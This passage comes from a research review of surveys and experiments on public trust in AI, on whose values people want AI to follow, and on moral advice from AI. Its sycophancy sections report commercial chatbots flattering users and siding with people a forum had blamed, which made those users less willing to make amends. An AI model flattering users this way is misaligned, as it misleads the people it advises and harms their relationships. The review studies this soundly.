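One reason is that people think AI is useful even if they doubt it is safe. In the Melbourne study, 65 percent agreed that AI systems are technically capable, for instance that they give accurate output, but only 52 percent agreed that they are safe and ethically sound. These two measures roughly match performance trust and moral trust, and performance trust may be enough for many everyday tasks.

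Speed and price matter too. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 34 percent of Americans use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 28 percent of all adults say one reason is to get information quickly. In finance, Morga (2026) notes in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* that the cost of a professional adviser can deter younger adults, whereas asking an AI costs little or nothing. Some people may have no good alternative. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. They may trust AI more because they have had to rely on it, or because they have fewer doctors' opinions to compare it with.

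A lot of use also involves little dependence on AI. Someone who asks a chatbot what a will is, and then sees a lawyer, has risked almost nothing. But in the Morning Consult poll, 58 percent of heavy users said they had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere.

All of these people chose to use AI. Patients, job applicants and borrowers often have no such choice, and may not know that a hospital, employer or bank is using AI. Employees have a degree of choice somewhere in between. In the Melbourne study, 70 percent of employees who use AI at work used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer, so individuals often adopted AI ahead of their organizations. But the choice is less free than it looks, because almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI.

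When an institution deploys AI, whether people accept it is probably a better guide to public reaction than whether they use AI themselves. In the Melbourne study, 86 percent of people said they would be more willing to trust a system if they could opt out of having their data used, and 84 percent said the same if a human could override it. For management decisions such as hiring and pay, 45 percent thought the most acceptable division was three-quarters human and one-quarter AI, and only 2 percent wanted AI alone to decide. These answers are about oversight and don't show whose morals people think the system should follow.

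### Whose values people want AI to follow

Americans are particularly doubtful about AI's moral judgment. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) cites a July 2026 Economist/YouGov poll in which 72 percent did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. But the question was about AI in general, and people might trust some designs more than others.

Before the release of ChatGPT, researchers put that possibility to 1,000 Americans. They described three imaginary systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. All were far more intelligent than people, "neither good nor evil", and very good at following the intent of their instructions. Some participants judged what the instructions should be, and others judged how far they would trust a system that had them. There were five options:

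- whatever the company that built the system wants
- whatever a wide range of people say they prefer
- the values of the system's users alone
- what the users would do if they had a very long time to think
- whatever the AI believes will have the best outcome for society, after considering many possibilities

Following the company's wishes scored poorly for all three systems, especially on trust. Following the users' values scored well for the assistant and the robot but poorly for the government adviser. Pursuing the best outcome for society scored well throughout. It makes sense that people would want the assistant, but not the adviser, to follow users' values. A patient's choice of comfort over chemotherapy is mostly private, so advice that reflects the patient's values seems appropriate. A law on assisted dying applies to everyone, and few people would want an official's personal values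 to settle it.

This seems to support steerable pluralism in private advice and, less securely, utilitarian advice in policy. The policy result is weaker because almost anyone can support "the best societal outcome", and a Catholic and a secular campaigner could both choose that option while expecting opposite laws. Respondents also had to assume that the AI was extremely capable, which removes ordinary doubts about competence. The poll didn't offer the option of an assistant that sets out several views and leaves the choice to the user, so it can't help much with the choice between a steerable system and an Overton one.

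To study values, Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, surveyed 157 people who grew up across 25 African countries and worked with or studied AI. They recruited most respondents through two 2023 workshops on trust and AI in Namibia and Ghana. Respondents rated their trust in AI in various situations, then described in their own words what trust meant to them.

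Many participants used technical terms such as reliability and transparency, but usually together with moral ones such as honesty and respect. Some saw trust as mutual and growing over time. Amugongo and colleagues connect this with African philosophies that define people through their relationships. In this view, a person can trust someone without being sure of their ability, as long as they believe the other person will act in their interest and try to meet their expectations. Standard scales measure this kind of trust poorly. The Melbourne questions cover reliance and data sharing, and even the MDMT, which includes goodwill, has no item on whether trust is mutual.

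The answers also reflect both of the main theories about AI and values. One respondent described trust as a feeling among people with common beliefs, which is close to the shared-values view. Another associated it with feeling safe to disagree with the people around them, which is closer to what an even-handed system might offer. These remarks suggest that researchers shouldn't assume everyone means the same thing by "trust", though two remarks can't show how common either view is.

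Respondents trusted AI less when it used personal data, as in finance, employment and policing. Of the 111 who lived in Africa, 76 trusted medical AI used by a local doctor or national hospital, compared with 16 of the 46 who lived elsewhere. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that respondents outside Africa may know more about racial bias in medicine, and that patients in Africa may know their local doctor personally. Both explanations are plausible, but the groups were small and may have differed in other ways. The sample also can't represent the public of any African country, since 90 percent had university degrees and everyone answered a questionnaire written in English.

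### AI agents that speak for people

If people want a say in an AI system's values, someone has to collect their views. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could help by speaking for them. Some of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. They asked 746 Americans, whom they recruited through Prolific, to help divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance. Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a topic picked at random:

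- **Direct Discussion**: the participant debated with four AI agents that played other members of the public, while a separate AI drafted the policy.
- **Pluralistic Agents**: an AI agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- **Single AI**: one AI interviewed the participant, considered mock interviews with four invented people and wrote the policy alone.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for Direct Discussion, 6.9 for Pluralistic Agents and 6.1 for Single AI. Participants also rated procedural justice, which includes whether the process upheld ethical and moral standards. On this measure, Direct Discussion scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than Single AI and Pluralistic Agents scored 0.25 higher, both modest differences. The small gap between the two could be due to chance.

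Anthis and colleagues say that the agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between Single AI and Direct Discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in procedural justice. The 68 percent matches their satisfaction questionnaire, but on the ten-point ratings the share is about 53 percent, calculated as (6.9 − 6.1) / (7.6 − 6.1). People generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in that judgment explained almost none of the remaining gap. Some people apparently want to take part themselves, even when an agent conveys their values well.

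The experiment measured the fairness of a consultation, not trust in a product. Participants had nothing at stake in the imaginary budget, so they didn't have to depend on any of the systems. All three processes tried to include several people's views, and none was openly partisan. The results therefore can't show whether people would trust an even-handed medical chatbot more than one that agreed with them. At most, they suggest that people find it fairer to have their view argued in a debate than to have one AI weigh everything alone, though the processes also differed in how much people had to do.

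In nearly 6,000 discussions among AI agents representing invented people, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write more or be less cooperative. A real consultation could therefore seem fair to everyone while favoring people who gave their agents such instructions. Eighty percent of participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

### Cause and real stakes

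Like the Zürich survey on nuclear power and pesticides, the Melbourne study can't show what causes what. Good experiences with AI may lead people to trust it. People with high incomes or AI training were more likely both to trust AI and to use it, so income or training may raise both. The two Melbourne surveys also had different respondents, so they can't show whether the people who lost trust were the ones who used AI more.

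Stated trust also changes easily. In September 2026, Morning Consult showed 1,522 Americans a set of 65 positive examples of AI in use, such as a tool that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis. Scribner reports that the share who trusted AI rose from 41 to 55 percent. The AI systems did not change during the survey, and a list of AI's failures might well have lowered trust. Nobody knows whether the increase lasted or changed anyone's behavior.

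People may not act on the concerns they report in surveys. KFF, an American health policy organization, found that 77 percent of the public worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41 percent of those who had used AI for their health had uploaded personal medical information. Some of these users may have been among the unworried, and others may have decided that an answer was worth the risk. Both figures are self-reported. To learn how trust affects a decision about chemotherapy, researchers would have to survey patients and then track which treatment they chose.

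## Experiments with AI that shares or opposes the user's values

Experimenters can test whether shared values cause trust by randomly assigning people to an AI system that shares their values or one that doesn't.

### Agents built from a person's own values

Mehrotra and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2021 with 89 people recruited through university mailing lists. Everyone filled in a questionnaire on the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and power. The researchers ranked each person's values and built five agents for that person. The first agent promoted the top two values, the second promoted the third and fourth, and so on down to the bottom two.

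Participants then imagined rescuing a hostage from a building. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added advice that expressed its values. For example, an agent that represented security and self-direction told participants to hand the kidnapper over to the police but let participants choose their own equipment. After hearing from each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

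The experiment failed its manipulation check, a test of whether participants noticed what the researchers meant to vary. People rated the agent with their third- and fourth-ranked values as more similar to themselves than the agent with their top two. Perhaps the advice was too bland to convey particular values, since almost anyone would approve of handing a kidnapper to the police.

Mehrotra and colleagues therefore set the five categories aside and compared participants' similarity ratings with their trust ratings. The correlation was 0.46, and in a separate regression perceived similarity accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in trust. This comparison has the same weakness as a survey, because trusting an agent may have led people to see its values as similar to their own. The 436 sets of ratings also came from 89 people, so participants who rated every agent high, or every agent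 low, on both measures would have strengthened the correlation without comparing any values.

More than 72 percent of participants chose the agent they had ranked highest on similarity and trust to go into the building with them. Choosing an agent is a little closer to relying on it than rating it is, though nobody was in danger. When 55 of the participants explained their choice, some mentioned shared values and others said their agent's advice was more balanced. None of the agents was designed to be balanced, so some people were apparently looking for balance without being prompted.

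### Chatbots that argue for or against the user

A much larger experiment avoids most of these problems. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, recruited a representative UK sample of 1,000 people through Prolific. They asked each person's opinion on one of five issues: quotas for women in leadership, the value of space exploration, higher taxes on the rich, the use of animals in research, and limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. Each participant then discussed the issue for three to five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers had told to argue for a randomly chosen side, so chance determined whether the chatbot agreed with the participant.

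The researchers scored opinions from −2 (against) to 2 (in favor), with 0 as neutral. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and the trust questions asked whether they had confidence in it, found it reliable and could trust it. The middle column below, calculated from the researchers' regression, shows how much higher people one point from neutral rated an agreeing chatbot than an opposing one, on average. The last column shows the share of the variation in ratings that participants' opinions and the chatbot's side together explain.

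| Rating of the chatbot | Lead of the agreeing chatbot | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.53 | 4.9% |
| Persuasiveness | 0.52 | 4.9% |
| Competence | 0.43 | 3.9% |
| Satisfaction | 0.36 | 3.0% |

Participants also found agreeing chatbots warmer. This is good evidence that agreement causes trust, and the gap was larger among people with stronger opinions. The effect is modest, however. Half a point on a five-point scale would matter to a company choosing between two designs, but nearly all the variation in trust among participants had other sources. The 31 percent in the hostage study looks much larger, probably because it compares two opinions about the same agent, and people who like an agent tend to rate it well on everything.

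People seem to have taken agreement as a sign of competence, because the agreeing and opposing chatbots were the same model with the same knowledge. The researchers used both sides of every question and neither side scored higher overall, so the difference in competence ratings is unlikely to come from GPT-5 arguing some sides better than others. The result fits the suggestion by Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher that trust based on values can affect judgments of performance.

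Eder and colleagues also made half the chatbots outgoing and half reserved, and found that people did not prefer a personality like their own. Introverts trusted the reserved chatbot less than extroverts did, perhaps because a conversation is hard to keep going when both sides are reserved. A general preference for similarity therefore can't explain the results for opinions.

None of the chatbots was balanced, so the experiment can't separate the shared-values prediction from the fairness prediction. Participants may have rated one chatbot higher because it took their side, or the other lower because it ignored their side's case.

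The study also varied the chatbot's opinions more than its moral values. Some questions concerned morality, such as whether animal research is unethical whatever its benefits, and others concerned practical matters, such as whether taxing the rich harms innovation. Two people who care equally about fairness can disagree about quotas for women, because one thinks quotas correct an injustice and the other objects that they judge people by their sex. A chatbot that opposed quotas would disagree with the supporter but might share their values. The researchers also deliberately chose low-stakes topics to avoid doing lasting harm, so the effect could be larger for a question like assisted dying.

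### Who changes people's minds

Participants in Eder and colleagues' study rated the chatbot that agreed with them as more persuasive and more trustworthy, but the one that opposed them changed their opinions more. After the chat, participants gave their opinions again and had moved on average 0.2 points toward the chatbot's side. According to the regression, someone who started one point from neutral moved between 0.3 and 0.4 points toward an opposing chatbot. With an agreeing chatbot, the same person moved at most about 0.1 points further in the direction they already leaned.

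Some of that contrast may be a statistical artifact. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nothing happens in between, and that drift would look like persuasion by an opposing chatbot. The experiment had no group that answered twice without chatting, so it can't measure the drift. The average shift of 0.2 points is more reliable because it compares people whom the researchers randomly assigned to opposite sides.

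In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide which patients should receive a kidney. Some participants had no AI, some received recommendations from an AI with ethical preferences like their own, and some received them from an AI with different preferences. Participants changed their decisions more often overall with the dissimilar AI. But when the AI disagreed with them, they were more likely to change their decision if its preferences were similar to theirs.

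These findings are compatible because an AI that shares someone's values rarely disagrees with them. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the similar AI might disagree with the person 10 times and change 5 decisions, while the dissimilar AI disagrees 50 times and changes 10. The dissimilar AI changes twice as many decisions, even though it succeeds in only 20 percent of its disagreements, compared with 50 percent for the similar AI. This may also help explain why Eder's opposing chatbots shifted opinions more, since a chatbot that agrees with someone has little to change.

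Narayanan and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the AI's recommendations displaying values similar to people's own, whether or not people perceived the AI itself as similar to them. If so, most research in this area may miss part of what leads people to follow an adviser, because it relies on questionnaires that ask how similar the adviser is to them.

The best argument in these experiments for an AI that shares its user's values is that the user may listen when it disagrees with them. A cancer patient who wants comfort may ignore a system that always recommends more treatment. The same patient might listen if a system that had consistently put comfort first recommended one round of chemotherapy to relieve pain. It is reasonable to take that recommendation more seriously, because a difference in priorities can't easily explain it. But the experiment can't show that people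 made better decisions when they deferred to the similar AI, because kidney allocation has no agreed right answer.

### Self-driving cars

A study of self-driving cars appears to be a counterexample. *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust* (Chen, Zu and Song, 2023) describes an experiment with 200 people in China whose questionnaire answers were strongly utilitarian or strongly deontological. Each watched a video in which a self-driving car was about to hit five people. In one version it changed course and hit one person instead, which the researchers classed as utilitarian. In the other it kept to its route and hit the five, which they classed as deontological. Participants then rated their trust in self-driving cars from 1 to 5.

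| Participants | Car that changes course and hits one | Car that keeps its course and hits five |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 3.36 | 3.80 |
| Deontological | 3.08 | 2.99 |

Both groups gave slightly or clearly higher ratings to the car that did not match their morals, the opposite of what we would expect if people trusted machines that share their morals. Chen and colleagues explain this by self-interest, arguing that people who look for the best outcome for themselves would rather deal with a partner who follows rules.

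This result deserves little weight. To confirm that participants were utilitarian, the researchers asked whether they would secretly report a friend's mistake at work in order to beat that friend in an election, and counted reporting as the utilitarian answer. That question tests selfishness, since a utilitarian in the ordinary sense would count the friend's interests equally and might well keep quiet. The "utilitarian" group may therefore have consisted largely of people who put themselves first, which would make an explanation in terms of self-interest almost inevitable. That explanation also fits the videos poorly, because the choice was between people on the road, not between them and the passenger. The article also gives conflicting numbers for the groups. According to one sentence in the results, trust was highest when utilitarian people saw the utilitarian car, which contradicts both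 the averages and the article's conclusion.

Self-interest has a clearer role in an earlier finding by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, which Chen and colleagues cite. People approve of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of others, and they like the idea of other people owning them. But they don't want to buy one themselves, even though they accept its morality as correct, and would rather have a car that protects its passengers at all costs.

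People who share an AI's moral views may still not want to use it. A patient might agree that a hospital should give its scarce intensive-care beds to whoever will benefit most, and still want a personal AI assistant that argues for the patient's own bed. That patient would endorse one set of principles for AI but choose an AI that follows another. Similarly, in the poll about imaginary AI systems, people were happy for a personal assistant to follow its users' values, but not a government adviser. Surveys and experiments about "ethical AI" need to specify whether the respondent is the customer, the passenger or the person on the road.

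### Agreement that earns too much trust

The main objection to AI that shares its users' values is that agreement can earn trust the system doesn't deserve. Sharing someone's values differs in principle from sycophancy, which means agreeing with whoever is asking. Eder's chatbots weren't sycophantic, because their side didn't depend on the participant's, but participants couldn't have known that from one five-minute conversation. If a chatbot gains half a point of trust when it happens to agree with someone, one designed to agree with everyone could presumably gain as much.

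Cheng and colleagues tested sycophancy directly in a study that *Science* published in March 2026. In one experiment, participants imagined being someone in a conflict whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of what that person had done or sided with the forum. In another, participants chatted live about a real conflict with GPT-4o, which Cheng and colleagues had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the reverse. The published version also has a third experiment, in which 801 people read a reply that supposedly came from either an AI or a person.

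The table shows how much the approving replies changed each answer compared with the disapproving ones. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, AI or human source (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
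| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Making amends meant apologizing, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behavior. In the live chats, participants were about 10 percent less willing to make amends after approving replies, and their intention to use the AI again was 13 percent higher. These measures were self-reported, but participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. They apologized or admitted fault in 75 percent of the messages after disapproval and 50 percent after approval. One likely reason is that the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

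If one accepts the forum's verdict, people in the imagined conflicts put more trust in the adviser that gave them worse advice, which is strong evidence that the trust was undeserved. The live chats are harder to judge because no outsider decided who was at fault. Some participants were probably in the right, and for them the approving chatbot was more accurate.

Participants also couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, partly because chatbots tend to express approval in neutral, academic language (Stanford University, 2026). One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Participants who talked to flattering chatbots described them as "objective" and "fair" about as often as those who talked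 to disapproving ones. This complicates the fairness prediction, because some people who say they trust an AI because it is fair may mean that it agreed with them.

Commercial chatbots flatter people without being told to. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. In cases where an online forum had unanimously or mostly blamed the user, the models still took the user's side 51 percent of the time. The human advisers were mostly strangers on the internet, who may be blunter than friends. A reader named Meng questioned the comparison in a letter in *Science*. The researchers replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral outsider. That choice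 seems reasonable for advice, but less so for emotional support. The researchers tested the models in 2025, so the percentages may not describe today's models.

### Comparisons with a neutral AI

Like Eder's, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were limited to comparing approval with disapproval. They had no neutral AI because people often took neutral replies as approval. Later researchers have tested more of the range between the two, and their results suggest that trust doesn't simply rise with agreement.

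Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, sycophantic, and so flattering that they glorified the user. About 1,000 people read the conflicts and rated the replies. Trust and perceived competence both rose with support up to a point, then fell as it became excessive. An experiment with only two conditions can't detect this pattern. But the conflicts were imagined, and people may spot exaggerated praise more easily when it isn't about them.

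In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants used an ordinary AI, an "objective" one or one of two sycophantic versions. The ordinary AI had the highest average trust, at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for the objective one. Extra flattery didn't raise trust, but removing the friendliness lowered it. Making a chatbot more candid may therefore reduce users' trust in it, even if its advice improves.

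Many people prefer an AI that agrees with them when they can choose. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people short, unlabelled conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one that offered several perspectives and a challenging one that looked for flaws in their reasoning. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often cited its objectivity.

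The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks, in one of the few experiments to go beyond a single session. A control group had no AI, and the other participants each discussed personal problems with an assigned AI 12 times. People assigned the sycophantic AI were more willing to act on its advice than those assigned the neutral one. The gap between how inclined they were to consult the AI and how inclined they were to consult friends and family was also smaller, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. All these effects are small, and it isn't known whether they grow over months of use.

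In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI. This result fits poorly with the earlier study by Cheng and colleagues. Perhaps much of the difference in that study came from the disapproving AI, which made people doubt themselves, and less from the flattery. Or participants in the new experiment may have heard the neutral AI as mildly approving, which would shrink any difference. The new experiment measured blame and perspective-taking rather than apologizing, so it isn't an exact repeat. But it suggests that comparing an approving AI with a disapproving one overstates the harm of flattery relative to a neutral answer.

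### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings as a possible remedy for people trusting flattering AI too much. In their study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the chat with one of three messages: that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

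Telling people they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery reduced moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. But people who saw the warnings were about as sure they had been in the right, and about as willing to make amends, as people who saw no label. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. The data are consistent with the warnings reducing people's belief that they were in the right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the smallest effect the researchers set out to find.

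Cheng and colleagues had also found that trust could change without a similar change in influence when they varied the supposed source of a reply. People rated their moral trust in a human adviser about one point higher than in an AI that gave identical advice, but the advice affected their judgment of the conflict by about the same amount in both cases. A drop in trust ratings is therefore weak evidence that people have become more careful.

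This matters for steerable systems, which are supposed to disclose whose outlook they use. A hospital could display a notice that its AI answers according to the patient's own values. The experiments didn't test such a notice, but the results for warnings give little reason to expect that patients would discount the advice much. Ibrahim and colleagues favor changing the model's behavior, for instance by having it include other people's perspectives or ask questions before it takes the user's side.

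## Experiments on moral advice from AI

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", an AI system that would help people act on their own principles. Users would tell it what they value, and it would gather the relevant facts and work out what those values imply for their decision. The idea adapts Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts, has no personal stake and is always consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the artificial moral advisor could advise one cancer patient to have more chemotherapy and another to go home, depending on their values. This makes it an early design for steerable pluralism.

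Most experiments on moral advice have tested a simpler advisor, which gives every user the same recommendation based on one principle. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, give two reasons for studying such advisors. A widely available system is unlikely to know each user's moral views in advance, and one that only repeated those views would be sycophantic. Neither reason is a strong objection to Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, because a chatbot can ask users what they value and tell them when they are misapplying their own principles.

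Any artificial advisor also has to overcome people's general dislike of machines making moral decisions. In 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found this dislike for decisions about driving, parole and medicine. It seems to come partly from the belief that AI has no inner experience.

### Which principles people trust

Myers and Everett ran four studies with a total of 2,604 people in the UK, and registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first study, 1,008 participants read two dilemmas, said what they thought should be done and then saw an advisor's recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to either human experts or AI systems, and both gave the same advice. Each participant saw one advisor who appealed to "the greater good" and another who said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

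In some dilemmas the harm was a means to saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. In others it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one person. The second study, with 1,030 people, replaced the side-effect dilemmas with choices between helping strangers and helping people close to home. One character had to choose between giving money to a malaria charity and helping to pay for a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

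Participants trusted the human advisors more than the AI in both studies. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, and they would blame someone more for following its advice. The table gives standardized coefficients for three predictors of trust, from analyses that include all three. Myers and Everett treated 0.3 as a small to medium effect.

| Dilemma | Advisor is human | Advice is non-utilitarian | Participant agrees with the advice |
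|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect (first study) | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Harm as a means (first study) | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Harm as a means (second study) | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Strangers or people close to home (second study) | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.49 |

Agreement is the strongest predictor in every row, although the comparison is rough because agreement is measured on a seven-point scale and the other two factors have only two values each. Participants gave their own opinion before they saw the advice, so the advice can't have caused the agreement. The preference for non-utilitarian advice is small once the analysis controls for agreement, and it disappears for the choice between strangers and people close to home. Apart from advice they disagreed with, people distrusted an advisor's willingness to harm someone for the benefit of others.

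That distrust makes sense for a patient, who might be the one sacrificed. Earlier research that Myers and Everett review suggests the distrust also depends on the advisor's role. People thought that someone who would help strangers ahead of friends and family made a worse friend but a better political leader. People might therefore trust an AI that allocates vaccines for a government more if it is impartial, but trust a personal assistant less for the same trait. The earlier poll about imaginary AI systems found a similar split.

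People also expect AI to be utilitarian. In the second study, participants were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did, and they trusted surprising advice less. In the last study, 377 people compared four unlabelled advisors and then guessed which was most likely to be an AI. The advisor that always recommended killing one person to save more was chosen by 48.5 percent. An AI advisor therefore has a small disadvantage with either kind of advice, because people dislike utilitarian advice and are surprised when an AI gives the non-utilitarian advice they prefer.

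In the same study, one of the four advisors refused to sacrifice one person to save five but agreed to sacrifice one to save about a thousand, which is roughly how a pluralist like W. D. Ross would weigh competing duties. Participants trusted that advisor less than one who always refused. Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisors more than those who change their minds, even for good reasons. The data only partly support this, because trust in the advisor who always favored the sacrifice was not clearly different from trust in the one who weighed the numbers. Still, the result suggests that people may not give an advisor much credit for judging each case on its merits, which matters for any system that combines moral principles.

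### Agreeing once with an AI

Participants who agreed with an AI's advice still expected to agree with their adviser less often in future than those who agreed with a human's advice. They seem to have attributed the AI's good advice partly to luck. The effect was small (0.10 in the first study and 0.19 in the second), but Myers and Everett think it means developers can't overcome people's aversion to AI advice just by matching it to the user's opinions.

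This would be a problem for the artificial moral advisor, whose purpose is to reason from the user's principles. But each participant got only one piece of advice from each advisor, and one answer gives little basis for predicting the next. A patient who had received twenty answers that reflected a wish for comfort might well expect the twenty-first to do the same. The advisors also never claimed to know what participants valued, so participants had no particular reason to expect further agreement. A fair test would need a system that explains whose principles it is using and gives advice on several problems.

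There are other reasons to interpret the aversion cautiously. Average trust in the AI advisors tended to be above the middle of the scale, so people trusted them less than humans but didn't exactly distrust them. The studies also measured trust with a single question about how trustworthy the advisor was, so an answer could reflect moral trust, performance trust or both. Participants also didn't have to depend on the advice.

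### When people prefer utilitarians

Research on trust between people gives a further reason to doubt that rule-based advice has a general advantage. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, had 930 North Americans play trust games that involved no AI. A player received 10 credits and could pass any number to a partner. The passed credits tripled in value, and the partner could then return as many as they liked. Before each of eight games, the player learned how the partner had responded to a version of a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital.

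Players preferred partners who shared their view. In the researchers' regression, those who favored the utilitarian choice rated utilitarian partners 1.22 points higher than deontological ones on a five-point trust scale and gave them 2.66 more credits. Those who favored the deontological choice rated deontological partners 0.79 points higher and gave them 1.49 more credits. Most players favored the utilitarian choice in this dilemma, so utilitarian partners earned more trust overall.

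The researchers also varied the dilemma, for example by changing how many people the harm would save and whether the gas was deadly. These changes had little effect compared with the players' own opinions. Bostyn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found a preference for deontologists largely because they used dilemmas in which most people oppose the sacrifice.

The experiment is limited by its use of one basic dilemma. The researchers also excluded 470 of their original 1,400 participants, mostly for failing a badly worded comprehension question, though the main results are the same with everyone included. A smaller pilot study found the same pattern when the dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, a case where most people reject the utilitarian choice.

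These results fit fairly well with Myers and Everett's, since both found that people's own views matter more than the type of moral reasoning. They differ on whether utilitarians are still at a disadvantage. Myers and Everett found a small one, whereas in the trust games utilitarians showed a stronger preference for their own side. Developers therefore have no single moral theory that would earn the most trust on every question. A system that always followed rules would do well on some dilemmas and badly on others, depending on what most of its users already thought.

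### Comparisons with a professional ethicist

Myers and Everett's advisors gave only brief advice, often about unlikely emergencies. People respond more favorably to longer advice on realistic problems. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 reader questions from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer the questions after seeing one example of Appiah's style. All the questions appeared after the model's release, so it could not have learned the published answers.

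In a pilot study, 187 people judged the advice from GPT-4 and Appiah without knowing who had written it. They included business students and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Participants rated the two sources about equally useful. When they saw both answers side by side, they chose GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. Ordinary participants chose it 59.6 percent of the time, the experts 55.5 percent and the students 51.3 percent, but only the first figure was clearly above half.

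The main experiment assigned 642 people to one of three groups. One group saw only the readers' questions and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. Another saw both answers with their sources and said which was more useful. The last group saw the answers without their sources.

| What participants saw | Choices that favored AI |
|---|---|
| The question only | 27.4% |
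| Both answers, with sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without sources | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues interpret the rise from 27.4 to 46.8 percent as evidence that aversion to AI fades once people see how good its advice is. That probably explains part of the rise, but the researchers acknowledge that the two groups also answered different questions. Someone might find an AI's answer more useful and still want to take a personal problem to a human. The last two groups are easier to compare because only the labels differed. Showing the sources reduced the percentage favoring the AI by about seven points.

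People mark advice down when they know it comes from AI, but only by seven points. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organizations could let people consider the arguments before learning who wrote them, though they recognize that this may be manipulative. Such a small difference seems a poor reason to delay telling patients that their ethical advice comes from a machine, particularly if trust is supposed to depend on knowing who is responsible for the advice.

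In four of the 20 cases the pattern reversed, and people favored the AI less after reading its answer. These cases tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move beach gear left unattended. Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and four cases are too few to establish a cause. But they may be a sign that people sometimes want a definite answer from an advisor, which would count against a system that only describes the options.

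### Less trusted but about as persuasive

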